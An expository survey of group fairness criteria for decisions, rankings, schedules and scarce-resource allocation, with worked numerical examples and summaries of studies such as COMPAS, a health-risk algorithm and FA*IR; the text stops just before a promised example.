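# Group Fairness Criteria for Ranking, Scheduling and Resource Allocation

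## Fairness criteria for yes-or-no decisions and why they do not carry over unchanged

Group fairness criteria are statistical conditions for comparing how a decision procedure treats different groups of people, such as women and men, or the residents of two districts. Researchers on educational and employment tests proposed several of them in the 1960s and 1970s and showed that they could not all be satisfied at once, as Matsui Smola and Smola recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026). Interest revived once lenders, courts and hospitals began to act on the predictions of machine-learning models.

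The best-known fairness criteria assume a procedure that makes a yes-or-no decision about one person at a time, such as whether to grant a loan or detain a defendant. Many systems instead rank job applicants, assign appointment dates, or divide a limited stock of homes, and the criteria need some adapting before they can be applied to these tasks.

### Four criteria and a table of counts

A model gives each person a score, $S$. The score estimates the probability that the person has the merit or need that should justify the benefit, written $Y = 1$ if they have it and $Y = 0$ if not. The decision-maker picks a threshold $t$ and says yes ($D = 1$) to everyone with $S \ge t$. $G$ is the person's group, and a group's base rate is the share of its members with $Y = 1$. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, catalogue a long list of criteria in this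 notation, many of them with several names. Four matter most here. For any two groups $a$ and $b$:

- Demographic parity: both groups get a yes at the same rate, whatever their merit or need. $P(D=1 \mid G=a) = P(D=1 \mid G=b)$.
- Equal opportunity: people with $Y = 1$ get a yes at the same rate in both groups. $P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=a) = P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=b)$.
- Equalized odds: equal opportunity, plus the same equality among people with $Y = 0$.
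- Calibration: among people with score $s$, the share with $Y = 1$ is $s$ in every group. $P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=a) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=b) = s$.

Equalized odds and equal opportunity come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

A hypothetical school system has 100 pupils in district A and 100 in district B. It wants to offer tutoring to pupils who would otherwise fail the year. A model gives each pupil a score of either 0.8 or 0.2, and the school system offers tutoring to everyone with 0.8.

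| | Needs tutoring (Y = 1) | Does not (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, score 0.8, offered | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A, score 0.2, not offered | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| B, score 0.8, offered | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| B, score 0.2, not offered | 4 | 64 | 68 |

The base rates of need are 50% in A and 20% in B. Equal opportunity holds because 80% of pupils in need get an offer in each district (40 of 50 in A and 16 of 20 in B). Equalized odds also holds, since 20% of pupils without the need get an offer in each district. Demographic parity fails because 50% of all pupils get an offer in A and 32% in B. Calibration fails too, since a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of need in A but only 50% in B.

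Even if the model were perfect and the school tutored exactly the pupils in need, the school would take 50 from A and 20 from B, which violates demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues object to the criterion for this reason, and also because a decision-maker can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the same percentage of each group is selected.

Calibration fails in the table for a reason that better modelling would not remove, short of perfection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can be calibrated in each group and also have equal averages across groups, both among people with $Y = 1$ and among people with $Y = 0$, in only two cases: equal base rates or perfect prediction. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached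 a parallel result for yes-or-no decisions from one identity:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

Here $p$ is the base rate, $PPV$ the share of selected people with $Y = 1$, $FPR$ the share of people with $Y = 0$ who get a yes, and $FNR$ the share of people with $Y = 1$ who get a no. If 80% of offers in B went to pupils in need, as in A, and offers still reached 80% of the pupils in need in B, B's false positive rate would have to be 5%, not 20%.

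The dispute behind both papers concerned COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer replied that the high-risk label was right about equally often for both groups. Both claims were true of the same score, which was possible because the groups' reoffending rates differed in the data, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

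However, the conflict concerns exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allowed small gaps between groups and found large sets of models that nearly equalized false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive value at the same time, even when base rates differed moderately. Anyone who can accept a gap of a few percentage points should check which criteria can be nearly met together before giving one up.

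### Rankings, schedules and allocations

Recruitment software ranks job applicants by score. The recruiter reads from the top and stops at a point that may not be fixed in advance.

In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) include inspection, maintenance and repair among the municipal services that use predicted risk to set priorities. If every site eventually gets a visit, the score affects only when the visit happens. The same applies to clinics that book appointments by predicted risk.

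Housing authorities have a limited number of units to allocate. *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (Jo, Tang and colleagues, 2022) cites figures showing that Los Angeles County had more than 69,000 homeless people and only around 30,000 permanent housing units in 2022. Each person seeking housing receives a vulnerability score from 0 to 17 based on a survey, and case managers use the score to recommend a type of housing. Most people on the list cannot get a permanent unit, however good the score is.

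### Capacity ties people's results together

Mitchell and colleagues point out that the usual way of evaluating predictions assumes that each decision can be judged separately, that a given mistake is equally bad whoever suffers it, and that all the decisions are made at the same time. If these assumptions hold and the score is a good estimate of the probability that $Y = 1$, applying a single threshold to everyone does the most good.

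When the number of places is fixed, decisions about different people are no longer separate. Selecting the $k$ highest scores still amounts to using a threshold, but the threshold is now the $k$-th highest score, so one strong late applicant can raise it and displace someone else. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, make the same distinction between classification, which labels each item independently, and ranking, which places items relative to one another.

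When places are limited, a fairness correction can take offers away from some people to give them to others. If the school can tutor as many pupils as it likes, it reaches demographic parity by making 18 more offers in B, and no one in A loses anything. If it has only 82 places, parity means 41 for each district. Nine pupils in A then lose an offer, and about seven of them needed tutoring. The nine who gain an offer in B come from the low scorers, of whom only 4 in 68 need tutoring.

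Scarcity also magnifies the effect of differences in how much information a model has about each group. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, simulated a predictor whose scores spread more widely in one group than in the other, as happens when that group has more detailed records. When there were places for only 1% of the population, a large majority went to the group with the wider spread. A model that seems acceptable at a 50% selection rate can therefore divide places very unequally at 1%.

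### Benefit comes in degrees

The four criteria distinguish only between a yes and a no. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) notes that a higher position in a ranking brings more visibility and more access to opportunities. A yes near the bottom of the list may therefore be worth little.

In an admissions example from Zehlike and colleagues, four women and four men compete for four interviews. The top four by score are three men and one woman. Replacing the fourth applicant, a man with 10 points, with the next woman, who has 8, gives two of each, so demographic parity holds for the interviews. But the officer interviews in ranked order, and the first two on the list are still men. Swapping the second and third applicants gives man, woman, man, woman. The same four people get an interview in either order, so $D$ does not change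 for anyone, and any criterion written in terms of $D$ gives the same result for both lists.

Yes-or-no criteria also ignore differences in waiting time. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, can cap follow-up appointments after a cancer test at 40% of cases and, within that cap, equalise the share of true cases in each group that get one. This is a useful form of equal opportunity under a capacity limit, but it treats an appointment next week the same as one in three months. Criteria for graded benefit have to replace the yes-or-no $D$ with a quantity, such as exposure (the expected attention a position receives) or waiting time.

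### One score, many cut-offs

A threshold criterion applies at its threshold and nowhere else. Consider ten applicants, five from each of two groups, in ranked order:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | A | A | A | B | B | B | A | B | A | B |

For the same applicants with the same scores, demographic parity can hold or fail depending on the length of the shortlist. An employer who shortlists six takes three of the five applicants in each group, so both rates are 60% and parity holds exactly. If the budget shrinks and the employer shortlists three, the rates are 60% for A and 0% for B. Some gap is unavoidable because three places cannot be divided evenly between two groups of equal size, but taking two from A and one from B would have kept it to 20 points. With a shortlist of eight ($k = 8$), parity holds again.

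Cut-offs change in practice. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, give the example of college admissions, where the number of applicants and places varies from year to year. They also trained a neural network on US employment data with a penalty for any difference between men's and women's average scores. The averages ended up almost the same, but the distributions still differed, so the gap in selection rates still depended on the cut-off.

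*Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020) explains that demographic parity holds at every threshold only if the scores have the same distribution in every group. Equalized odds at every threshold requires the same distribution across groups among people with the same $Y$, and Hardt and colleagues note that any threshold on such a score satisfies the criterion. When a score can take infinitely many values, equal selection rates at any finite number of thresholds do not establish parity for the score as a whole, as Matsui Smola and Smola show. A real list is finite, so one can check every prefix, meaning the first $k$ positions for each $k$, but the result applies only to that list.

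Parity at every cut-off also conflicts with calibration. With unequal base rates, no score can have the same distribution in both groups and be calibrated in both. In the yes-or-no setting, calibration and equal error rates can be partly reconciled. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows that when the data are informative enough, one can build a calibrated score that gives equal error rates at one chosen cut-off, and builds one for COMPAS. Such a score would suit a court that always uses the same cut-off. It gives much less protection in a ranking that readers may stop reading at any point, because a calibrated score with equal error rates at every cut-off would still need equal base rates or perfect prediction.

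### The price of fairness

Where one person's place is another's loss, a criterion usually costs something in total benefit. The price of fairness measures that cost:

$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{\text{benefit of the best unconstrained solution}}{\text{benefit of the best solution that meets the criterion}}$$

A price of 1 means that fairness causes no loss. Bachmat and Livni Navon also define the price as a difference, which is easier to explain to a committee but harder to compare between systems of different sizes. In the school with 82 places, the offers in the table go to 56 pupils in need, while the best allocation under demographic parity reaches about 49.3 in expectation. The price is about 1.14 as a ratio, or 6.7 pupils as a difference.

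The price of fairness depends on how strictly one applies the criterion and on which solutions one permits. *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2019) describes a planning committee that must allocate two generators between two villages before it knows where a storm will strike. In village A, two houses lose power with probability 0.4, and otherwise none do. In village B, three houses lose power with probability 0.7, and otherwise none do. Sending both generators to B serves the most houses in expectation, 1.4, but leaves A with nothing. Sending one to each village serves 1.1, and a house without power then gets a generator with probability 0.5 in A and 0.33 in B. If the committee accepts a gap of up to 0.2 between these probabilities, one generator each is the fair allocation that serves the most houses in expectation, and the price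 of fairness is 1.4/1.1, or about 1.27.

No fixed split of whole generators makes the chances exactly equal, but a lottery can. If the committee sends one generator to each village with probability 0.8 and both to B with probability 0.2, a house without power has a 0.4 chance in either village. The expected number served is 1.16, so the price of fairness is 1.21. This is lower than the price of approximate fairness in this case because the committee can randomise. The ratio does not measure whether villagers would accept a lottery.

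### The order of work

Choosing and using a criterion for one of these systems goes best in this order:

1. Specify the decision. Settle who gains from it, which groups to compare, what $Y$ stands for and how well anyone can measure it.
2. Choose a criterion that fits the form of the benefit. Minimum shares or exposure suit a ranking, rates of receipt suit a fixed stock of places, and waiting times suit a schedule.
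3. Apply it, either while training the model or by post-processing, which means changing how the system uses the scores without retraining. Estimate the price of fairness before committing.
4. Audit the system in use, at the cut-offs and dates that people actually face, and repeat the audit when capacity changes.

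## Deciding who gains, which groups to compare and what counts as merit or need

Before choosing a formula, a decision-maker has to decide how a high position affects a person, whose interests count, which groups to compare and what the score should measure. Changing any of these answers can make a fair list unfair.

### Attention that helps and attention that harms

Most fairness measures for rankings treat a high position as an advantage. As Zehlike and colleagues describe them, the main measures require a set share of visibility for protected groups, usually groups that have historically faced discrimination. This suits a job shortlist, but not a list of benefit claimants to investigate for fraud, where the same rule would require investigating a set share of people from a disadvantaged group.

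When selection harms people, it usually matters most how often the procedure selects those who gave no cause for it. Suppose an agency investigates 100 claimants in each of two districts:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claimants | 100 | 40 |
| Fraudulent claimants investigated | 50 | 20 |
| Honest claimants investigated | 50 of 900 (5.6%) | 80 of 960 (8.3%) |

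Demographic parity holds, because 10% of claimants in each district face an investigation. If $Y = 1$ means fraud, equal opportunity holds too, because half of the fraudulent claimants in each district face an investigation. Yet an honest claimant in the south is 1.5 times as likely to face an investigation as one in the north. An agency that wants to protect honest claimants has to compare the districts' investigation rates among people with $Y = 0$.

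Attention can also help some people and harm others. *Signed Exposure* (Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues, 2026) studies software agents that start conversations on a user's behalf, for example on a dating platform. Some people welcome these contacts and others do not. The paper therefore distinguishes exposure parity, where groups receive contacts at equal rates, from burden parity, where they receive unwanted contacts at equal rates.

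Suppose a platform with 100 women and 100 men can contact 20 people, and it picks the ten most willing from each group. The selected women have an average probability of 0.7 of welcoming contact and the selected men 0.8, so the platform can expect three unwanted contacts among the women and two among the men. The least willing woman selected has a probability of 0.4, and the most willing man not selected has 0.6. If the platform contacts him instead of her, it can expect 2.4 unwanted contacts in each group, but it contacts nine women and eleven men. The platform can equalize both the contact rate and the expected rate of unwanted contact only if the people it selects from each group are equally willing on average.

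Leshchikova and colleagues applied this to a survey of 2,499 users of one dating platform, where women were less willing than men by 0.30 standard deviations:

| Share of users contacted | Women's contact rate ÷ men's, most willing users first | Women's contact rate ÷ men's, burden parity | Women's unwanted contacts ÷ men's, exposure parity | Welcome contacts lost through exposure parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
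| 10% | 0.54 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 2.3% |
| 25% | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.29 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 0.2% |

Equalizing contact rates across groups reduces the number of welcome contacts very little, so the platform's choice is mainly between two kinds of fairness. The fewer people it contacts, the more the two kinds differ.

Errors in the scores can hide the problem. In a simulation based on the survey, Leshchikova and colleagues doubled the measurement error in women's scores. Women's contact rate rose from 0.62 to 0.90 of men's, which an auditor who counted only contacts would have recorded as an improvement. But the extra contacts went to the wrong women, and women's unwanted contacts rose from 0.73 to 1.61 times men's.

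The survey figures reflect what people said they would welcome, so they may not carry over to real behaviour or to other platforms. The conflict between the two parities does not depend on these figures, and it also arises when groups are equally willing but unwanted contact hurts one of them more. In the paper, opt-outs also take priority over parity, so a platform should not contact people who have refused.

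### Whose interests count

The items in a ranking are often different from the people whom fairness is meant to protect. For example, one dataset in the survey by Zehlike and colleagues has 10,201 Airbnb listings in Hong Kong, Boston and Geneva. Researchers rank the homes but define the groups by the host's gender.

When a home-rental site compares how much attention men and women hosts receive, the result can depend on whether it counts homes or hosts. Suppose a page shows ten homes, six belonging to one man and one each to four women. If every home gets 10% of the attention, men's and women's homes do equally well on average, but the man receives 60% of the attention and each woman 10%. If every host gets an equal share, each receives 20%, and each of the man's homes gets about 3%. The host is the better unit if the concern is who earns a living from the site.

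Rankings also affect the people who use them. When a home-rental site spreads attention more evenly among hosts, guests may see less suitable homes. The site may also serve some guests worse than others, for instance if its predictions are less accurate for older people, and comparing hosts would not reveal this. In public services, an early place on a list can burden the person listed and benefit someone else, as when a restaurant inspection burdens the owner and protects the diners. Whoever sets the criterion should therefore write down who gains and who loses from an early place, and compare groups both among those who gain and among those who lose.

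Research practice is a limited guide to these choices. Zehlike and colleagues found that papers on fair ranking rarely give any reason for choosing a dataset except that it was available and had scores to sort by. A method that equalises attention between groups in such a dataset may never have been tested on the kind of unfairness it was designed to correct.

### Two groups, many groups and overlapping groups

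The simplest methods compare two groups, such as women and men. Others handle traits with more than two values, or more than one trait. Methods that handle several traits can treat each one separately or combine them.

Checking fairness separately by race and by gender can hide the exclusion of a whole group. Suppose eight people apply for four interviews: two Black women, two Black men, two white women and two white men. An employer who interviews the two Black men and the two white women has chosen half of each gender and half of each racial group. This satisfies demographic parity for both traits, but no Black woman gets an interview.

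Combining the traits exposes this gap, but the number of groups grows quickly. Three genders, three races and two disability statuses make 18 groups, and a shortlist of ten cannot include someone from each. Many of these groups will also be too small to compare rates meaningfully. A workable compromise is to check each trait separately, then the combinations that are large enough to measure or have a known history of exclusion.

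A list may have the right numbers from every combination of groups and still not address intersectional discrimination, the extra disadvantage people face when they belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. The scores may already reflect that disadvantage, and the correction can add to it. Zehlike and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that when a system maximises total score subject to a minimum share for each trait, the loss in score can fall most heavily on historically disadvantaged combinations of traits.

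Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, in *Fairness in Ranking, Part II*, classify nine methods, mostly for training a fair ranking model or reordering a model's output. Four of them accept only one trait with two values, and none handles intersectional discrimination. The methods also assume that the system knows who belongs to which group. *Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking* (2023) cites evidence that fair-ranking methods can lose their guarantees, and even deepen a group's disadvantage, when software guesses people's group membership.

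### What a gap in scores means

Average scores often differ between groups, and the right criterion depends on why. Zehlike and colleagues cite the maths section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, where the average score in 2015 was 598 for Asian, 534 for white, 457 for Latino and 428 for Black test-takers.

To explain the disagreement about such gaps, the survey uses a framework by Friedler and colleagues (2016). It separates a person's true qualities from what anyone can measure, and both from the final decision. Since nobody can observe the true qualities directly, everyone who uses a score makes an assumption about how well it reflects them. The framework describes two extremes:

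- "What you see is what you get": the score is close to the truth, so a gap in scores is a gap in merit.
- "We are all equal": the groups do not differ in merit, so a gap in scores comes from the way they were measured.

Suppose a Black applicant scored 528 and a white applicant 584. On the first view, the white applicant is stronger by 56 points. On the second, an applicant's strength depends on how far they scored above their own group's average. The Black applicant scored 100 points above and the white applicant 50, so if scores are equally spread in both groups, the Black applicant is stronger.

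The argument for taking scores at face value is that a place should go to the person best able to use it now. If the SAT predicts who will pass first-year maths, admitting less prepared students without extra teaching may lead them to fail, whatever caused the gap in preparation. This is close to what philosophers call formal equality of opportunity, under which the candidate with the best relevant qualifications wins.

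The argument for correcting scores is that a test can measure privilege along with ability. Zehlike and colleagues quote Khan and colleagues (2021), who argue that the SAT overestimates the ability of students who can afford a lot of test preparation and underestimates that of students who cannot. If so, even a college that selects only on ability should not compare raw scores.

A position between these two is that a gap in preparation can be real and still be undeserved, because some children went to worse schools. Luck egalitarians, who hold that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose, would rank applicants within each group and take the best from each list. A follower of John Rawls would ask what each person's qualifications would have been if equally talented people had been given equal prospects.

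A rule that reserves places for a group can rest on a claim about measurement, that scores understate the group's merit, or on a claim about justice, that the group should get the places even if the scores are accurate. Evidence that the SAT predicts grades equally well for all groups would weaken the first claim but not the second. People who argue about such a rule should say which claim they are making, since otherwise they may collect evidence that has no bearing on their disagreement.

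The criteria from the previous section rest on assumptions of this kind. Demographic parity is easiest to justify if the groups have equal merit, or if differences in merit are undeserved and the decision should offset them. Equal opportunity and equalized odds require equal treatment of people with the same $Y$, so they are only as trustworthy as the record of $Y$. Some ranking methods have a setting that moves gradually from one view to the other, but someone still has to justify the value chosen.

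### When cost stood in for need

Researchers can sometimes check a score against a second measure of merit or need. US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a leading tool for calculating these scores in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

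The study covered primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The tool used the previous year's insurance claims but not race. It predicted patients' medical costs, although it was meant to find those with the greatest health needs.

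The score was well calibrated for cost but not for health. Black patients in the top 5% of scores went on to cost an average of $35,541 a year, and white patients $34,059. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

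Both results are possible because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care such as transport, work and childcare, and to Black patients' lower trust in the health system and worse experiences with doctors. When a group receives less care than it needs, an accurate prediction of its costs understates its needs.

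A simulation of the effect on the programme replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real tool would have to predict.

A second experiment was closer to what a developer could do. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the target. "Avoidable cost" means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores:

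| Target of the model | Share of patients who are Black | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Selecting patients by chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share who were Black. The patients selected this way accounted for less of the total cost but almost as much of the avoidable cost, which is the part such programmes might be able to reduce.

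Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random from those with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and choosing the ones with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. A human check after the score is therefore a weak safeguard when the score decides which patients the doctor considers.

After the study, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, and in this trial, which did not involve a version in use, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They then worked together, unpaid, on better measures of health for a future version.

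Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that developers could fix such a bias by choosing a better target, without any new statistical technique. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, took the case as a reason to model causes explicitly, including ones missing from the data, such as access to care. The two approaches are complementary, because developers need to understand how a record was produced to know whether it is a good target. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect target, because a diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor, so people with poor access to care may have unrecorded illnesses.

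Auditors who accepted cost as $Y$ would have found the tool calibrated, so the choice of target deserves at least as much scrutiny as the choice of fairness criterion.

### When nobody can be sure who is better

Even with a good target, the evidence often leaves doubt about who has more merit. Suppose A and B apply for one job, and the evidence makes it 55% likely that A is the better candidate. An employer who sorts by score gives A the job every time, although B is better in 45% of such cases. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, consider this unfair to B. Under their criterion, A gets the job with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45.

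For longer lists, the criterion requires the following for every candidate $x$ and every $k$:

$$P(x \text{ is placed in the top } k) \;\ge\; \phi \cdot P(x \text{ is truly among the top } k)$$

The number $\phi$, between 0 and 1, sets how strict the rule is. At $\phi = 1$ the two probabilities must match exactly, and at $\phi = 0$ the rule doesn't restrict the employer's choice. At $\phi = 0.8$, B needs at least a 36% chance of the job (0.8 × 0.45), so the employer may choose A up to 64% of the time.

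A system can satisfy the full criterion by drawing a merit for each candidate from the distribution that the evidence supports, then sorting candidates by these draws. Each candidate's chance of being placed in the top $k$ then equals the probability, given the evidence, that they belong there. For $\phi$ between 0 and 1, an optimisation program can find the randomised ranking with the highest utility among those that meet the criterion.

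The loss in expected merit is often small. In one of the paper's examples, A certainly has merit 1, while B and C each have merit 1 or 0 with equal probability. If there are two places, sorting always includes A and gives an expected total merit of 1.5. The full criterion, with ties broken at random, includes A with probability 0.92 and each of the others with probability 0.54, which gives an expected total of about 1.46. The ratio of the two totals, called the price of fairness, is 1.03.

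The loss in expected merit can also be very large. Suppose an employer has one majority candidate, known to have merit 1, and ten minority candidates. One of the ten has merit 1.1 and the rest have merit 0, but the employer cannot tell which is which. The majority candidate is certainly not the best, so the full criterion gives this person no chance and each minority candidate a 10% chance. Expected merit drops from 1 to 0.11. Singh and colleagues use an example like this to show that the criterion encourages employers to learn more about minority candidates, since an employer who could identify the best one would get 1.1. But an employer who has to decide before learning more loses most of the expected merit.

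This happens because the criterion depends only on who is better, not by how much. Singh and colleagues reply, in a related case about risky research grants, that the definition of merit should reflect large differences if they matter. A lower $\phi$ also limits the damage, but neither remedy is reassuring when someone could die because of a wrong choice.

The probabilities also contain value judgements. Singh and colleagues describe an admissions officer who believes that rich applicants' test scores partly reflect private tutoring. The officer could subtract some points, but Singh and colleagues would rather the officer state how likely each level of merit is, given an applicant's score and wealth, because others can examine and dispute that estimate. If the estimate is biased against a group, the lottery based on it will be too.

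The most common objection to a lottery is that it is hard to defend to the people who lose. A rejected applicant who was just as good as the winner gains little from having had an equal chance. Nobody can easily verify that a single draw was honest, either. Lotteries are easier to accept on a shopping site, which shows the same products thousands of times, because chance evens out and an auditor can check how often each product appears.

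Singh and colleagues accept that a single random draw is fair only before it takes place, but reply that choosing the highest-scoring candidate is no fairer. An employer who picks a candidate with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90 is choosing almost arbitrarily, and the rule only makes the choice easier to defend. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) adds the philosopher John Broome's argument that everyone with a claim to a scarce good is owed some chance of it. The paper also warns that when many decision-makers keep choosing the same people, they never learn how the others would have done. These arguments are strongest when candidates are nearly tied and do less to justify passing over someone who is 95% likely to be better.

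Singh and colleagues tested twice whether their fairness criterion makes rankings less useful. With film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, full fairness lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2% in the most extreme settings. They also built a paper recommender for a 2020 data-mining conference, which gave 213 users sorted lists and 248 users randomised ones. Randomisation roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure. Users in both groups viewed about 10.8 pages, but those with randomised lists read fewer abstracts, 2.7 on average against 3.7. The difference in abstracts read was not statistically significant, though with so few users the test could have missed a real loss.

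Later work returns to fairness between groups. Rastogi and Joachims (2023), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, address scores that are less certain for one group, often a minority with less data. Their criterion matches a group-fair lottery among the candidates who have merit, and they tested it on simulated data, US census data and Amazon searches. *Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking* instead uses the uncertainty in the scores to correct for past bias with less loss of ranking quality.

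## Setting minimum shares near the top of a ranking

The earliest way to extend demographic parity to rankings was to apply it to each prefix of the list, so that a group's share of the first $k$ positions stays near a target for every $k$. An auditor can use this criterion to measure how far a finished list departs from the target, and an employer can use it to build a list with a minimum number of people from the group in each prefix.

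### Measuring a finished list

Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, compare a protected group's share of the top 10, top 20 and so on with its share of the whole list. They divide each gap by the logarithm of the cut-off, so that gaps near the top count for more, and add up the results. Dividing the sum by $Z$, the largest value possible for a list with the same members, gives a score between 0 (parity at every cut-off checked) and 1:

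$$\text{rND} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=10,20,\ldots}^{N}\frac{1}{\log_2 i}\left|\frac{\text{protected people in top } i}{i}-\frac{\text{protected people in list}}{N}\right|$$

Suppose a list of 30 applicants includes 15 women, with 3 in the top 10 and 9 in the top 20. Women's share falls short of 50% by 0.20 at the first cut-off and 0.05 at the second, and the gap at 30 is always zero. Dividing each gap by the base-2 logarithm of its cut-off and adding the results gives 0.20/3.32 + 0.05/4.32, or about 0.072. If all the men came first, the gaps would be 0.50 and 0.25, and the sum would be 0.208. The list's score is the ratio of the two sums, 0.072/0.208, or about 0.34.

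A variant called rKL can handle more than two groups because it replaces the simple gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The same list scores only 0.11 on rKL. When Yang and Stoyanovich ranked the defendants in the COMPAS data by number of prior arrests and compared racial groups, the ranking scored 0.23 on rND and 0.04 on rKL. Scores on different measures are therefore not comparable. A third measure, rRD, uses the ratio of protected to unprotected people and is meaningful only if the protected group makes up at most half of the list.

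A list with 7 women in the top 10 and 11 in the top 20 would also score 0.34 on rND, so an auditor has to look at the counts to see which group is ahead. Moving the three women in the top 10 from positions 8–10 to positions 1–3 does not change the scores. And since a random shuffle of the applicants would rarely score exactly 0, the auditor still needs a way to tell whether a nonzero score reflects unfairness or chance.

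### Testing each prefix against chance

Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, solve this last problem with a statistical test. Their model of a fair list is one that somebody builds by tossing a weighted coin for each position. With probability $p$, the target share, the position goes to the best remaining protected candidate, and otherwise to the best remaining candidate from outside the group. If the first $i$ positions contain $x$ protected candidates, the probability that $i$ tosses would produce $x$ or fewer is

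$$F(x;i,p)=\sum_{j=0}^{x}\binom{i}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{i-j}$$

The prefix fails if this probability is no greater than the significance level $\alpha$, which is the accepted risk of rejecting a fair prefix.

With $p = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a top 3 without a protected candidate passes, because three tosses produce none with probability 0.125. Four tosses produce none with probability 0.0625, so the first protected candidate must appear by position 4. One is enough in the top 6, where the probability of at most one is 0.109, but not in the top 7 (0.0625). Two are enough in the top 8 (0.145 for at most two) but not in the top 9 (0.090). The third must therefore appear by position 9, so the top 10 must contain at least three.

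Doing this for every prefix gives a table of minimum counts, here for $\alpha = 0.1$:

| Prefix length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| p = 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| p = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| p = 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

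A list has to pass at every prefix, which gives a fair list many chances to fail. If each prefix is tested at level 0.1 with $p = 0.5$, a list of ten built by fair coin tosses fails somewhere with probability 0.129, and this probability rises with the length of the list. FA\*IR therefore tests each prefix at a stricter level $\alpha_c$, chosen so that a fair list as a whole fails with probability 0.1. For $p = 0.5$, $\alpha_c$ is 0.0207 for a list of 100 and 0.0096 for a list of 1,000. If the tests were independent, a list of 100 would need a stricter level of about 0.001. The actual correction is milder because each prefix contains all the shorter ones, so their results tend to agree.

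The correction loosens the requirement at the top of the list. At a level of 0.0207, the first protected candidate need not appear until position 6, and the top 10 needs only two. Testing a list of 100 therefore gives a weaker guarantee for the first ten positions than testing only those ten. If readers rarely look past the first page, it makes sense to test only that page.

### Merging two sorted queues

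To build a list that passes, FA\*IR sorts the protected candidates and the others into separate queues by score. It then fills the positions from the top. If the table requires another protected candidate at the current position, it takes the remaining one with the highest score. Otherwise, it takes the candidate with the highest score from either queue.

The example below uses the uncorrected counts for $p = 0.5$. M and W stand for men and women, and the numbers are their scores:

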